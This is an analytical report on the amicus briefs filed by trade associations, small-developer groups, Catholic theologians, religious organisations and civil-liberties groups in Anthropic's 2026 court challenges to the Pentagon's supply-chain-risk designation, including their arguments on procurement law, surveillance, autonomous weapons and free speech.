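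The associations' main argument in the California brief concerned government purchasing rules (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). A company that wants to sell technology to the Pentagon has to spend heavily before it earns much. Anthropic had obtained FedRAMP High authorization, the government's most demanding security certification for unclassified cloud services, as well as clearances for its offices and staff. Companies make these investments because they expect the government to follow its own procedures, which include notice, a chance to respond and a reasoned written decision. If an official can skip those steps after a contract disagreement, government business becomes "contingent on political favor rather than the rule of law." The associations predicted that companies would then reconsider whether the work was worth the risk, which would benefit China.

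The first part of this argument is persuasive, but the prediction, as the associations stated it, is less so. OpenAI made its Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Google made one about two months later, so large companies evidently still wanted the business. A supplier that fears the designation can leave the market, but it can also stay and accept whatever terms the Pentagon wants, which the associations said little about.

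The trade associations avoided taking Anthropic's side in the original dispute. They told Lin that they had not come "to defend Anthropic's contract positions," to question the Pentagon's requirements or to "opine on the merits of any particular AI safety restriction." They wrote that the Pentagon "may contract with providers on whatever terms it prefers," as long as it obeys the law. An association with hundreds of members can rarely say anything that a large member strongly opposes, and OpenAI and Google, both members of at least one of the four groups, had their own dealings with the Pentagon to protect.

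The associations also devoted about a page to free speech, arguing that punishing Anthropic for its perceived views would be unconstitutional even if the government called it procurement. They cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing an organization for its advocacy. Their members had their own interest in the argument, since the associations counted terms of use as a form of speech by those members.

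Three days later, Industry Trade Associations (2026) made most of the same arguments in the D.C. case. There they could also rely on Section 4713, which normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and let it respond before acting.

### What the April and June briefs added

By April 22 the associations had more time and more information. Their second D.C. brief was 5,961 words long and left out the statement that they were not defending Anthropic's contract positions.

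The Industry Trade Associations instead made a new argument about commercial terms. For more than thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available products where practicable, and to add to the seller's usual terms only what the law requires or what is normal commercial practice. The associations classed Anthropic's restrictions as commercial terms and argued that nothing in procurement law allows the Pentagon to respond to a disagreement over such terms by declaring the seller a security risk.

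This argument helped Anthropic more than anything the associations had written in March, because it treated the two restrictions as a normal part of selling software. But a preference for commercial products does not oblige the Pentagon to buy any particular one, or to accept terms it considers unworkable. The argument also fits Anthropic's case imperfectly, since Claude Gov was not the standard commercial product.

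The associations also made a new argument about the structure of the 2018 act. The act allows exclusion or removal orders, which can cover all of a department's purchases but require consultation with the council and 30 days' notice. Section 4713 provides a narrower power, which covers a single purchase or a class of purchases. The associations argued that Hegseth had used the narrower power to get the effect of the broader one, because his designation covered every Anthropic product and every Pentagon purchase. They compared the designation to debarment, the formal procedure for banning a contractor, which federal rules forbid agencies to use as punishment. The government replied that it had only kept Anthropic's software out of work on Pentagon contracts. The associations answered that this would leave Anthropic "virtually no way" to reach the Pentagon market once the six months were over.

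They also urged the appeals court not to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Contractors were already paying to comply with the designation, and if no court could review it, they could have gone on paying indefinitely.

The associations then questioned whether the Pentagon believed its own explanation. Michael had said in a sworn declaration that the Pentagon was still working with counterintelligence and law-enforcement officials to assess whether Anthropic's models "may contain technical exploits." The Pentagon had apparently found no evidence of sabotage, then, when it made the designation. The associations also cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. This evidence makes the Pentagon's claim of urgency harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that Claude was safe.

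Most of the other new material was about how hard it would be to comply. Under the procurement rules for Section 4713, a ban covers anything a contractor uses in performing the contract, including tools that the Pentagon never sees. A contractor therefore had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Some members used Claude to write code, others to test whether their products met government security standards or to find software vulnerabilities. Many had found no good substitute for Claude in some of this work. In some cases, replacing it would take at least six months, the same amount of time the Pentagon had given itself. Davies's memorandum allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances," and a Pentagon office had to request them.

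These details are more useful to a judge than the general warnings in March, but the associations again named no companies and gave no dollar amounts. Parts of the passage also closely follow Microsoft's brief, including its list of "re-engineering and re-procurement" costs. The same law firm, Crowell & Moring, prepared both briefs, so they are not fully independent accounts of what contractors were experiencing.

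The June 16 brief in California adapted the April text to Section 3252. Industry Trade Associations (2026) stressed that this statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that Anthropic was one. The Pentagon had not reported any result from the counterintelligence review it described in March. The associations also objected to an agency changing a signed contract just to remove a seller's term that officials disliked. That objection would apply to Hegseth's policy of putting "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, wherever the policy altered an existing agreement. But the associations again conceded that the government may contract on whatever terms it prefers.

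Because they adapted the April text for their June brief, the associations told Lin that the Pentagon was enforcing the Section 3252 designation through new and existing contracts, even though she had blocked it in March. The Section 4713 designation remained in force because the D.C. judges had refused a stay, so it probably caused much of the continuing cost that the associations attributed to Section 3252. They also still asked whether the ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic was coming, nearly three months after the government's lawyer had conceded that it had no legal effect.

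### Small suppliers and the problem of untraceable code

ACT | The App Association, which represents mostly small software developers, filed its own briefs in both courts. It agreed with Anthropic that the designation was unlawful and violated the First Amendment, but it wrote mainly about the practical effects on companies with no legal department and little money to rebuild products. In the announcement of the first brief, ACT's president, Morgan Reed, asked, "What does 'conduct[ing] any commercial activity' even mean?" (ACT, 2026).

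The association's most distinctive contribution was to explain why a small supplier might be unable to comply even if it tried. Many programmers use Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read files, write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. The code it writes is plain text, just like a person's, and carries no mark of its origin. In its June brief, ACT (2026) gave examples that it said came from discussions with members:

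- A two-person startup sells logistics software to a major Pentagon contractor and wrote all of its testing software with Claude Code. Nothing in the finished product reveals this.
- A defense contractor's programmer uses more than 800 open-source packages, which are pieces of free software that other people maintain. The programmer cannot find out which maintainers used Claude.
- A supplier manages its projects with an online service whose engineers rebuilt the interface with Claude Code a few months ago. The supplier has no right to know how the service was built.

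The association also described an engineer who pastes faulty code into Claude, asks what is wrong and writes the correction herself. It was unclear whether that counted as commercial activity with Anthropic.

These examples show convincingly that nobody could remove every trace of Claude from military software, but the designation may not have required that. A finished open-source package that a volunteer wrote with Claude's help is not obviously an Anthropic product, and Amodei had argued in March that the designation applied only to Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts. A sensible official might well have agreed with him, but a small supplier could not count on every official to do so. Its larger customers might also demand Claude-free software just to protect their own contracts. The association expected some developers to respond by maintaining separate versions of their work with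 different AI models, which would be expensive for a very small company.

The association compared this with the case of a communications-equipment maker that Congress restricted in 2018. Federal agencies then spent several years working out the details and invited public comment, so suppliers could anticipate the restrictions and explain their difficulties. That process was slow for a real security threat. An agency facing an emergency could not always wait so long, but the Pentagon did not treat Claude as an emergency in its own offices.

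The App Association may not be independent of Apple, which Bloomberg reported in 2022 supplied more than half of its funding. In the D.C. case, the association stated that no publicly held company owned 10 percent or more of it, and that only the association and its lawyers had paid for the brief (ACT, 2026). Both statements could be true even if Apple provided most of the association's general budget, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and the rule on funding covers only money meant for the brief. The association's funding doesn't affect the merits of its arguments about small developers, but it does make the brief weaker evidence of a spontaneous protest by small companies than the association's description of its membership suggests.

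### Which large companies took part

The California docket for March lists a brief from Microsoft supporting Anthropic but none from Google, Amazon or Apple, although Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* reported that all four had filed. Alexander Turner, who pressed Google's lawyers to file a brief, also wrote that Google did not.

The error may have come from confusing companies with the groups they fund. Digital Watch notes that Google, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia help fund Chamber of Progress, an industry group that joined a free-speech brief. The Clearinghouse lists unnamed "private companies" among those that filed in June, so one of the three could have filed then. But the report of their support was about the March filings, and it was wrong about those.

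| Company | Own brief in March? | Known position or conduct | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, in California | Wanted a pause and a settlement | Sells products containing Claude, including to the Pentagon; investor |
| Google | No | Publicly quiet in March; accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April | Investor; listed as an affiliate |
| Amazon | No | Took no position in court in March | Investor; its cloud business is listed as an affiliate |
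| Apple | No | Took no position in court in March | Helps fund a group that filed for Anthropic, and reportedly a second |
| Nvidia | No | Took no position in court in March | Investor; helps fund a group that filed for Anthropic |
| OpenAI | No | Made its own Pentagon agreement in February | Direct competitor |

All six companies belong to at least one of the four trade associations. Members do not sign the associations' briefs and may disagree with parts of them, so this brief cannot be taken as a statement of any member's views. Membership allowed a company to benefit from the argument without openly opposing Hegseth, which was useful to anyone negotiating with the Pentagon. The associations said that only they, their members and their lawyers had paid for the brief, so a large member could have contributed, although there is no evidence that one did.

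Microsoft had the most obvious commercial interest, because the designation directly threatened its own sales. It told Lin that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it supplied to the Pentagon and other customers. It described a "close business relationship" but did not mention that in November 2025 it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train and run AI models, agreed to invest up to $10 billion at the same time. Microsoft's interests did not all favor Anthropic, since it also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which could gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

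Google and Amazon had at least as much at stake. Anthropic's disclosure statement lists Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, as affiliates. Both companies have invested in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and offer Claude to their cloud customers. They also sell to the military, so they might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon if Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had been enforceable as written. The trade associations raised this problem, without naming either company, when they asked whether a cloud platform that does military business could host Claude "alongside dozens of other AI models," even for customers with no connection to defense.

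### The restrictions and the fear of the designation

Microsoft and the trade associations could have made most of the same arguments if Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to lower its price, so those arguments seem to reflect fear of the designation rather than support for Anthropic's restrictions. The App Association could have used the same examples. The trade associations could have kept almost everything they wrote about procedure, commercial terms and the cost of removing Claude, and would have lost only part of the free-speech argument. Microsoft would have had to delete only a few sentences about surveillance and war from its brief.

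The briefs are therefore strong evidence that the industry feared the designation power, but very weak evidence that it supported the two restrictions and no evidence that it opposed them. Some executives may have agreed with Anthropic and kept quiet, because trade associations look for positions their members can share and individual companies had reason to avoid provoking the Pentagon.

The companies' own contracts are better evidence of what they would accept than their trade associations' arguments. On April 22, the associations told the D.C. judges that the Pentagon must not punish a supplier for its terms. About a week later, Google, one of the largest companies they represent, reached a deal with the Pentagon.

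## Catholic theologians and other religious supporters

On March 13, fourteen Catholic scholars filed a brief that dealt almost entirely with Anthropic's restrictions and argued that the company was morally right to refuse both uses. Four trade associations told Judge Lin the same day that they would not judge the restrictions. When the scholars filed in the D.C. case three days later, they cited popes, American bishops and a self-driving-car company, but no statute or court decision. "We are not legal scholars," their organizer, Charles Camosy, explained in *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, an interview published by his university, The Catholic University of America.

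### The fourteen scholars

Camosy, an associate professor of moral theology, was most concerned about autonomous weapons and asked colleagues whether they shared his view. He and three of them wrote the substance of the brief. Joseph Vukov teaches philosophy at Loyola University Chicago and belongs to an AI research group for the Vatican's department for culture and education. Brian Boyd, a moral theologian affiliated with the Institute for Advanced Catholic Studies in Los Angeles, is also lead author for the AI Ethics Council of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Brian Patrick Green teaches ethics to engineers at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley. He is also director of technology ethics at the university's Markkula Center, which announced his part in the brief in *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown*.

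The other ten mostly teach theology at Catholic universities, including Fordham, Dayton and DePaul. The lists of names in the two filings differ slightly. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) names Michael Griffin among the fourteen in California, while the D.C. brief lists Thomas Berg of Notre Dame instead. The text seems to have changed very little, since the long extracts from the California brief in OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* match the D.C. version.

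Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), as the group called itself in court, wrote that they did not "speak for the broader Catholic Church." They denied any "general partiality to Anthropic as a company," and said many of them had different views about what AI could achieve and where Anthropic and its competitors were taking it. Only they and their lawyers had written or paid for the brief. As academics, they had far less money at stake than Microsoft or the trade associations.

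Green, one of the four authors, was among about 15 religious thinkers who met Anthropic's staff in late March, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. He came away thinking that the company's power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom" and that its staff knew it. Some of the Christians there had at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, he told the Washington Post, in remarks that appear in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*. Green found the staff "very sincere." The meeting took place after both March briefs were filed, so it could not have influenced them. The group filed again in the D.C. case on April 22, but that version was only 25 words longer, by the counts in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

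### Privacy, dignity and subsidiarity

The theologians began their case against mass surveillance with the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which says that nobody has to reveal the truth to someone who has no right to know it. They traced this protection to human dignity, which in Catholic thought gives each person rights but also concerns their relationships with one another. Private conversation serves those relationships, so they argued that a government that takes such conversations and uses them for another purpose harms the relationships and, in the end, the dignity of the people in them. They thought this was especially true of the military. They wrote that a government that treats relationships as "mere sources of data" is totalitarian.

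The theologians acknowledged that Catholic teaching does not make privacy an absolute right. Their argument could allow, for example, a wiretap on a particular suspect. They thought mass surveillance by the Pentagon "clearly oversteps" the limit, but did not say where the limit lies.

They also relied on subsidiarity, which they took from Pope Pius XI's encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931). It holds that the smallest and most local body able to do a job should do it, so a family or town should act before a state, and a state before the national government. Mass surveillance gives a distant central authority the power to watch and judge individuals, and takes some of the power to decide away from local police and officials, who know the people concerned and have to live with the results. The theologians feared that individuals would be caught in a "kafkaesque bureaucracy" with no knowledge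 of their daily lives, and that central surveillance could be a step toward totalitarianism.

The privacy argument applies more clearly to phone calls and messages than to commercially bought data, which was probably a large part of Amodei's worry. A list of phone locations from a data broker isn't a conversation, and the theologians did not explain how their account of communication applies to it. Subsidiarity applies more easily to such data because it concerns who holds the power to monitor people, however the government got the data.

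But under subsidiarity, national governments also do the jobs that smaller bodies cannot, such as catching foreign spies. A Pentagon official could accept the principle and claim an exception for national security. The best reply is probably that searching for particular spies does not require keeping a file on everyone.

The theologians' premises also support a broader conclusion than the one they drew. Human dignity does not depend on citizenship, so an argument from dignity should apply to a Canadian or a Pakistani as much as to an American. Anthropic's restriction protects only Americans, and the company supported the use of Claude for foreign intelligence. The theologians wrote throughout about domestic surveillance and did not mention this difference. The Google employees who petitioned Jeff Dean had limited themselves in the same way, but they acknowledged it in a footnote.

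### Just-war reasoning about autonomous weapons

The just-war tradition, which Catholics trace to Augustine and Aquinas, includes rules for when a state may go to war and how it may fight. The theologians relied on the rules for fighting, known as *jus in bello*. Proportionality forbids using excessive force in an attack relative to its legitimate military goal. Discrimination, or noncombatant immunity, forbids attacks on people who are not taking part in the fighting.

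They argued that a human being must make a "particular" judgment on both questions before any act of violence can be just, and that these judgments are "prudential—not mere pattern matching." Prudence in this tradition is the practical wisdom to see what is right in a concrete situation that no rule fully describes. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without meaningful human oversight, so nobody makes the judgment. Such a weapon therefore fails the conditions for a just act of war "by definition," however well it works.

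The theologians also gave reasons that do not depend on Catholic teaching. Autonomous weapons make it harder to say who is responsible for a death. Speaking to Crux about a bad decision in which no human took part, Vukov asked, "whom do you blame?" The weapons also speed up military decisions, perhaps until people can no longer take part, and bypass the careful thought that life-and-death decisions deserve. The theologians called these reasons important but less authoritative than the argument from *jus in bello*.

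Camosy went further than the brief. The day after the California filing, he posted that "the very notion of what it means to have a just war" was at stake, according to Zeale's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company's suit against government*. In the interview with his university, he imagined a swarm of drones choosing which members of a group to kill. He doubted that this would be war in the Catholic sense, since in that tradition war has always been something human beings do. He spoke only for himself here, and the argument could backfire, because if fighting by machines is not war, it is less clear that the rules of war apply to it.

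### What a defender of automated targeting could answer

The theologians' conclusion follows from their premises. If every just attack requires a human judgment and an autonomous weapon attacks without one, better sensors or software cannot make its attacks just. The difficulty is deciding which real weapons the argument covers.

A naval commander might activate a weapon that attacks any submarine it detects in one stretch of ocean over the next six hours, after considering whose submarines are likely to be there, what they are doing and whether civilian vessels could be at risk. The weapon would then pick the target. If the commander's judgment about that area and period is specific enough, the weapon meets the theologians' condition and may not count as autonomous in their sense. If someone has to judge each submarine separately, the argument also rules out some naval mines, which are much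 older than AI. The theologians reject every weapon that fits their definition, but they do not say in the brief which reading is right, so it is unclear which weapons those are.

The Pentagon could use that uncertainty. Its policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Crux cites a 2018 government report that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and circumstances. An official could say that a commander exercises that judgment by deciding to launch. The theologians clearly wanted more than that, but "meaningful" oversight isn't a precise standard either.

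A defender of automated targeting could also argue that soldiers kill civilians because they are tired, frightened or angry, or have only seconds to decide. If a machine proved in realistic tests to kill half as many civilians, requiring a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. The likely reply comes from Camosy's account of the just-war tradition. He said human moral responsibility is at its core, and that algorithms cannot be morally responsible for killing anyone. On this view, it matters who decided as well as how many people died. Readers who judge weapons only by their results will not find that persuasive, and the 2,580-word brief had little room to convince them.

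The remark about pattern matching applies more strongly to proportionality than to discrimination. Telling a tank from a school bus is largely a matter of recognizing patterns, and machines may come to do it better than people. Telling whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep is harder, because it depends on his intentions. Deciding whether destroying a bridge justifies killing five people standing near it is harder still, and a different kind of problem, because someone has to weigh military advantage against human lives, and no amount of data can determine how much each should count.

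The natural answer to Vukov on responsibility is to blame the commander who launched the weapon, as after a missile strike. This works if the commander could roughly foresee what the weapon would do. It works badly if the system's own makers cannot explain its decisions, and the OpenAI and Google employees said this was true of current models. The theologians' point about responsibility is therefore strong against the AI of 2026 but might weaken as the technology becomes easier to understand. They ranked it below the *jus in bello* argument, but a secular judge would probably find it easier to use.

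### Where they parted from Anthropic

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude was not reliable enough. The theologians called their own position "more strident" and said they would oppose these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable."

The theologians still wanted to support Anthropic on reliability, so they used the self-driving car company Waymo as a comparison. Waymo expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. The theologians said Waymo accepts the risks inherent in driving, such as other people's unpredictable behavior, but not the risk of a malfunctioning device. Generative AI's errors are of the second kind because they come from the statistical way the system produces answers, so a company that held Claude to Waymo's standard could not let it choose targets.

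The comparison makes Anthropic's caution look ordinary, which was useful when the Pentagon was treating it as a threat. But Waymo can count crashes over millions of miles on public roads, and nobody has comparable records for AI in combat. The comparison also sets a standard that a machine can meet, so a weapons maker could promise a system ten times better than a human soldier at sparing civilians, and anyone who relied only on the Waymo argument would have to take the offer seriously. That is presumably why the theologians repeated, right after the comparison, that they opposed the weapons in principle.

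Green told Crux that Anthropic "does not completely reject the possibility" of its AI being used in such weapons, while the Catholic Church rejects them completely. He thought the two might eventually disagree over this, but that for the time being they should "make common cause."

The theologians were less careful about where the restrictions came from. They wrote that both "flow directly" from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training its models on a set of written principles. But the restrictions were contract terms about what customers could do, and Anthropic had been willing to give up most of its other limits in the negotiations. The method may reflect the same values, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept these two restrictions.

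The theologians came closest to the legal question in their last sentence, which said Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen," not as a threat to the supply chain. Acting morally does not show that a company is harmless, and a judge could not lift the designation because of theological objections to the weapons. But the brief does make it easier to believe that the restrictions were not an odd pretext invented by Anthropic, since people with no stake in Claude had reached similar limits from a much older body of thought.

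### What the popes and bishops have said

The brief's Church sources on weapons begin with a November 2013 Holy See statement. The theologians also cited a June 2025 letter in which the American bishops called human control over "any weapon system" essential, and a February 2026 news report that the Holy See had renewed its call for a moratorium. They described the moratorium as an even stronger stance than the Vatican's earlier criticism. But a moratorium is a pause, so by itself it is closer to Anthropic's position of "not yet" than to the theologians' position of "never."

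The theologians could have cited better authorities. Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former technology executive, quoted two of them in a March 18 column for the National Catholic Reporter (McGuire, 2026). *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, warns that surveillance technology threatens "the boundaries of a person's inner life." Pope Leo XIV's message for the 2026 World Day of Peace calls handing decisions about life and death to machines a "destructive betrayal" of the humanist principles that civilization rests on. That language supports an objection in principle much more clearly than a call for a moratorium does. The theologians cited neither document, and they relied on a CNN article for Pope Francis's warning about "a surveillance society."

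Leo presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 25, about a month after the last supporting briefs in the D.C. case. In it he called for AI to be disarmed and regulated in the service of humanity, Wagman (2026) reported in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, stood beside him at the Vatican and acknowledged that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing." Olah's presence showed that the Vatican was willing to be seen with Anthropic while the company was suing the Pentagon, but it was not papal support for the lawsuit.

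Church leaders also wanted international rules, for which a restriction in one company's contract is a poor substitute. The theologians reminded the court that Francis had called in 2023 for a treaty to regulate AI. McGuire noted that the Holy See's representative had asked for the moratorium on autonomous weapons at the 2026 U.N. Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

### Catholic comment on the brief

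McGuire praised Anthropic more warmly than any other Catholic commentator. He wrote that the company's two conditions "were moral absolutes," not corporate policy preferences, and that the Pentagon had turned the language of national security against conscience. This overstated Anthropic's position, since the company had never permanently ruled out autonomous weapons. McGuire was also personally involved with Anthropic's product, having spent months in dialogue with Claude and listed it as co-author of his book *The Soul of AI*.

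Neither Crux nor OSV News quoted a Catholic who opposed the brief. The doubts came from people who supported it or wrote about it sympathetically. Boyd called Anthropic "an imperfect corporation" that deserved a defense because it had given up profit for basic principles. McGuire agreed that private companies should not permanently replace lawmakers and that Congress must eventually set the rules, but he thought a company had to maintain limits while Congress did nothing. Crux's report stated that the government, not a contractor, decides the limits on the technology it uses, provided it can find a willing partner.

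A Catholic defender of the Pentagon could build on that point. The Catechism assigns the judgment of whether a war is just to the public authorities responsible for the common good, and gives suppliers no such role. But that passage concerns the decision to go to war, and the Catechism also says that moral law still binds everyone once fighting has begun. The passage gives Hegseth better grounds for choosing another supplier than for punishing Anthropic for refusing.

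In the spring, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies met religious groups at a roundtable called the "Faith-AI Covenant." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation and safety were skeptical of the effort. Religious approval is valuable to a company that wants to be known as ethical. The theologians' disclaimer about partiality offered some protection against being used to improve Anthropic's reputation, though the company could benefit from their support whatever they intended.

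### Conscience as a legal claim

Camosy thought that a company keeps some moral responsibility for a powerful product after selling it. He said corporations are not persons in the full moral sense, but the people who run them are responsible for the decisions they make. In Catholic social teaching, those people are stewards of what they make, with duties to God and to the common good. He argued that if a Catholic hospital's government contract came up for renegotiation and officials demanded that it prescribe contraceptives for birth control, its leaders should refuse.

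The example suggests why a Catholic scholar might care about a software contract. Catholic hospitals, schools and charities do a lot of work with public money, and a government that can blacklist one contractor for a moral refusal could do the same to them. The example supports a right to refuse, but not a right to keep the contract. Camosy left lawyers and courts to decide whether the law protects such a refusal.

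Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, took up that question on the legal blog Balkinization after Lin's preliminary injunction. He proposed that Anthropic was "a kind of corporate conscientious objector" and could invoke the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. This 1993 law allows the federal government to substantially burden a person's religious exercise only if it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. The designation might well fail that test, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead.

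The Supreme Court held in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that the act protected a chain of craft stores whose owners objected on religious grounds to insurance coverage for some contraceptives, so a business can make such a claim. May cited two Vietnam-era cases, *Seeger* and *Welsh*, to show that an objection need not involve belief in God. In both, the Court treated men without conventional religious beliefs as religious objectors to military service. He thought the closest match was *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), in which the Court protected a Jehovah's Witness who quit a factory job rather than make tank turrets, even though other Witnesses accepted such work. May pointed to Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and to the written constitution that guides Claude's values, which he thought had something in common with religious doctrine.

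May acknowledged several weaknesses in the religious-liberty argument. Anthropic does not object to all AI weapons, and in *Gillette v. United States* the Supreme Court refused draft exemptions to men who objected only to a particular war. He replied that a religious-liberty claim does not have to be perfectly consistent, and that moralists have long distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable uses of a weapon. In 1944, for example, the Jesuit theologian John Ford accepted precision bombing but condemned the bombing of whole cities. May also saw practical reasons for Anthropic to avoid the argument. Making it would not repair relations with the Pentagon, it could make the company look "cult-like," and people who sympathized with Anthropic might not want corporations to have stronger rights of conscience.

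The claim is weaker than May suggested. Hobby Lobby belonged to one family with a shared faith, while Anthropic's owners include Google and Amazon, and Amodei did not describe his objection as religious. In *Seeger* and *Welsh*, the Court interpreted the wording of the draft law. In *Thomas* itself, it said that the Constitution's guarantee of free exercise covers only beliefs rooted in religion. The theologians' brief weakens the claim further by describing Anthropic's restrictions as a "technical judgment" about current AI. A belief that a product isn't ready can be sincere and even conscientious without being religious. May nonetheless considered the religious claim "just as strong as any involving speech." Anthropic evidently disagreed, since the Clearinghouse's summary of its D.C. claims includes free speech and due process but not religion.

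### The Faith Family Technology Network and other religious supporters

The theologians were the only religious group to file its own brief in the March rounds. The Faith Family Technology Network joined them in the D.C. case on April 22, when its lawyer, Rakesh Kilaru, filed, with the parties' consent, a 3,530-word brief supporting Anthropic. The docket entry does not indicate the brief's arguments.

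The group is very probably the Faith, Family and Technology Network. The economist Glen Weyl co-founded and co-chairs the network, according to Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl*. He also leads a research team at Microsoft, another of Anthropic's supporters, but this personal link is not evidence that Microsoft was involved in the brief.

Two weeks earlier, an opinion article in Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper owned by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had made a broader religious case for Anthropic. It also appeared on the Institute for Family Studies website as *Heaven help us* (2026). The writers promised to defend the rights of conscience, "however imperfect those who exercise them are." They complained that technologists, corporate lawyers and a few civil-society groups had dominated the debate over AI policy while religions mostly stayed out of it. They urged people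 of all faiths and none to use their power as voters or funders to make the government end its "vindictive retribution" against the company. This argument requires less agreement with Anthropic than the theologians' brief does, because someone who thinks the company is wrong about autonomous weapons can still believe that the government should not punish it for refusing.

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined the investors' brief in April. That month, 20 religious leaders also sent a letter about autonomous weapons to the leaders of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees. In the letter, which Axios (2026) published first, they wrote that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine." They called the Pentagon's policy on human judgment ill-defined and pointed out that the secretary of defense could change it at any time without asking Congress.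 The committees were about to debate the annual defense policy bill, which could have turned a limit like Anthropic's into law.

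## Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups

On March 9, four days before the theologians filed, five free-speech and technology groups gave Judge Lin a brief. It dealt almost entirely with the law, which the theologians left to lawyers. In FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), the groups argued that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech and by trying to change what Claude says. A week later, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology-policy nonprofit, submitted a brief about surveillance to the judges in the D.C. case. It was attached to the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

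### The five groups and their interests

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) has defended speakers of all political views since 1999. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has defended the rights of technology users for 35 years, often in lawsuits over government spying. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank, and members of the First Amendment Lawyers Association litigate free-expression cases. Chamber of Progress, founded in 2020, is a trade group for technology companies. It calls itself progressive, but some critics call it a corporate front that opposes regulation and unions.

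The five described themselves as "ideologically diverse," which is fair on economic questions. EFF wants stricter privacy laws for the kind of company that funds Chamber of Progress, and Cato distrusts most regulation. But all five regularly oppose government control of online speech, which makes their joint brief less surprising. EFF and Chamber of Progress worked together again in August on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which supports the defendants in a copyright suit over AI training.

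Chamber of Progress had the most obvious financial interest. Its funders include Google, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Meta and Uber. *Marc Andreessen*, a page by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, also lists the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a funder. The groups gave Lin a link to the list of funders but did not name any. Several of the funders own stakes in Anthropic or build their own AI models. A ruling that the design of a model is protected speech would help them fight regulation unrelated to the Pentagon.

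### Punishment for speech

For the retaliation claim, the simpler of the two, Anthropic had to show under *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022) that officials acted against it because of protected speech and would not have done so otherwise. FIRE and its partners told Lin that the officials' own statements showed their motive. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "ideological whims" and "virtue signaling" when he announced the designation, and promised to find a "more patriotic" service. Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex." Trump had called the company "RADICAL" and "WOKE."

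The speaker in *Wilson* lost because his colleagues on a college board had only censured him. Several rulings from 2025 helped Anthropic more. In those cases, federal judges in Washington struck down Trump's executive orders against law firms he disliked. Those orders had also used government contracts and security clearances to punish the firms. Perkins Coie, which represented the five groups, had won one of these cases itself, though the brief relied on other firms' cases.

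The groups also made a coercion claim, based on the rule that officials may not threaten legal penalties to suppress future speech. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), after a Rhode Island commission hinted at prosecution to pressure distributors to stop selling certain books. The groups compared the designation to a campaign that a federal appeals court stopped in 2015, in which a sheriff tried to make credit-card companies abandon Backpage, a classified-advertising site. Hegseth had likewise tried to cut Anthropic off from the businesses it depended on.

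Causation is harder to prove than the groups suggested. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei published his refusal, so that statement cannot explain the threat. The statement may have influenced Hegseth's decision to carry out the threat, and Amodei had already publicly called for limits in January. But the government could reply that Hegseth was reacting to a rejected contract term and would have done the same if Anthropic had rejected it in private. In March the groups' main answer was that the rejection was also protected, because Claude's restrictions express Anthropic's values. Their retaliation claim therefore relied heavily on the more disputed theory behind their compelled-speech claim.

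The Pentagon also had a buyer's ordinary right to refuse a seller whose terms it dislikes, though a buyer normally has no power to make other customers stop buying too. In a footnote, the groups conceded that the Pentagon "arguably has more leeway" in choosing its contractors, but pointed out that Anthropic was mainly challenging the designation, not the loss of its contract. The ACLU and CDT likewise wrote that the Pentagon had "not merely declined to sign a deal" but had punished the company.

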